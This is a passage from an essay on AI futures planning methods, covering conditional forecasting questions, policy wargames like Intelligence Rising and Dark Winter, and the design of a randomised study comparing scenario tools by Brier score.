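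In Foreign Affairs in 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a compromise in which planners write scenarios and then draw from them short-range questions that forecasters can answer and others can score. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

Such questions can test a ministry's beliefs before anything has happened. Suppose the ministry gives fast progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress 75. It thinks a public model will complete some two-week tasks by next summer with 60 percent probability if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. These estimates imply a 30 percent chance overall (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2). If good forecasters say 45 percent, the ministry should raise its probability of fast progress to about 63 percent, or revise the 60 and 20 percent estimates.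 If it changed those to 50 and 30, the same forecast would imply a 75 percent chance of fast progress. The forecasters can't tell the ministry which estimates to change, but if it accepts their forecast, it can't keep them all.

### Playing a scenario out

Role-play is another way to add events to a bare configuration. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, reviews tools for thinking about the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and notes that most leave the audience passive. Novels and films also have to entertain, so they tend towards extremes and robots. Avin thinks researchers pay too little attention to realistic role-plays that draw on data, and the chapter led directly to one, a game called Intelligence Rising.

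In a wargame, participants take opposing roles and see which strategies emerge. A scenario writer can simply state that a minister ignored warnings about an AI system, but someone playing the minister has to decide whether to ignore them while facing players who represent a rival state and an impatient developer. If players repeatedly refuse, the scenario needs a better reason for that step. If they give in every time, officials learn something about the pressure on the minister, although a volunteer risks much less than a real minister.

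Avin warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a session, and that a session's quality depends heavily on the facilitators and the expertise of the people present. The transport experiments also suggest that a player who wins with a licensing law will probably think better of licensing laws, even if the win came from other players' carelessness. Officials should therefore play the same future several times, in different roles.

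Published results from AI games are limited. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had. This is useful to know because two agencies could seem to disagree about policy when they actually disagree about a definition. But it doesn't show that the exercises improved participants' recommendations.

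*Dark Winter*, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack, suggests that games are most trustworthy when their findings can be checked independently. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash. Officials could check both findings without a real outbreak. An AI game might similarly reveal that no one in government has the legal power to inspect an unreleased model, which a lawyer could confirm. A game's prediction of how a rival state would react to a licensing law is much harder to check.

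### A test for the box

None of the experiments described here tested morphological analysis or included questions about AI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) consulted 15 experts on research priorities for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and checking forecasts against partial evidence ranked among the most important topics. The paper classes scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, neither statistical nor judgemental.

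A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign officials to a morphological box, a scenario matrix, a single detailed path or a plain briefing with the same facts. Before and after, everyone would answer the same AI questions, all due to resolve within a year, and the researchers would compare Brier scores. They could also check whether each person's probabilities added up to one.

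The difficulty is that the study needs many people. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups requires 16*σ*²/*δ*² people in each, where *σ* is the spread of scores between individuals and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If scores typically vary by 0.10 and an improvement of 0.02 would matter, each group needs 400 people, or 1,600 across the four groups. Using the first round of answers as a baseline, as the transport study did, would roughly halve the total if people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7. Eight hundred officials is too many for one ministry, but several governments could share the study and have the first results within about a year.
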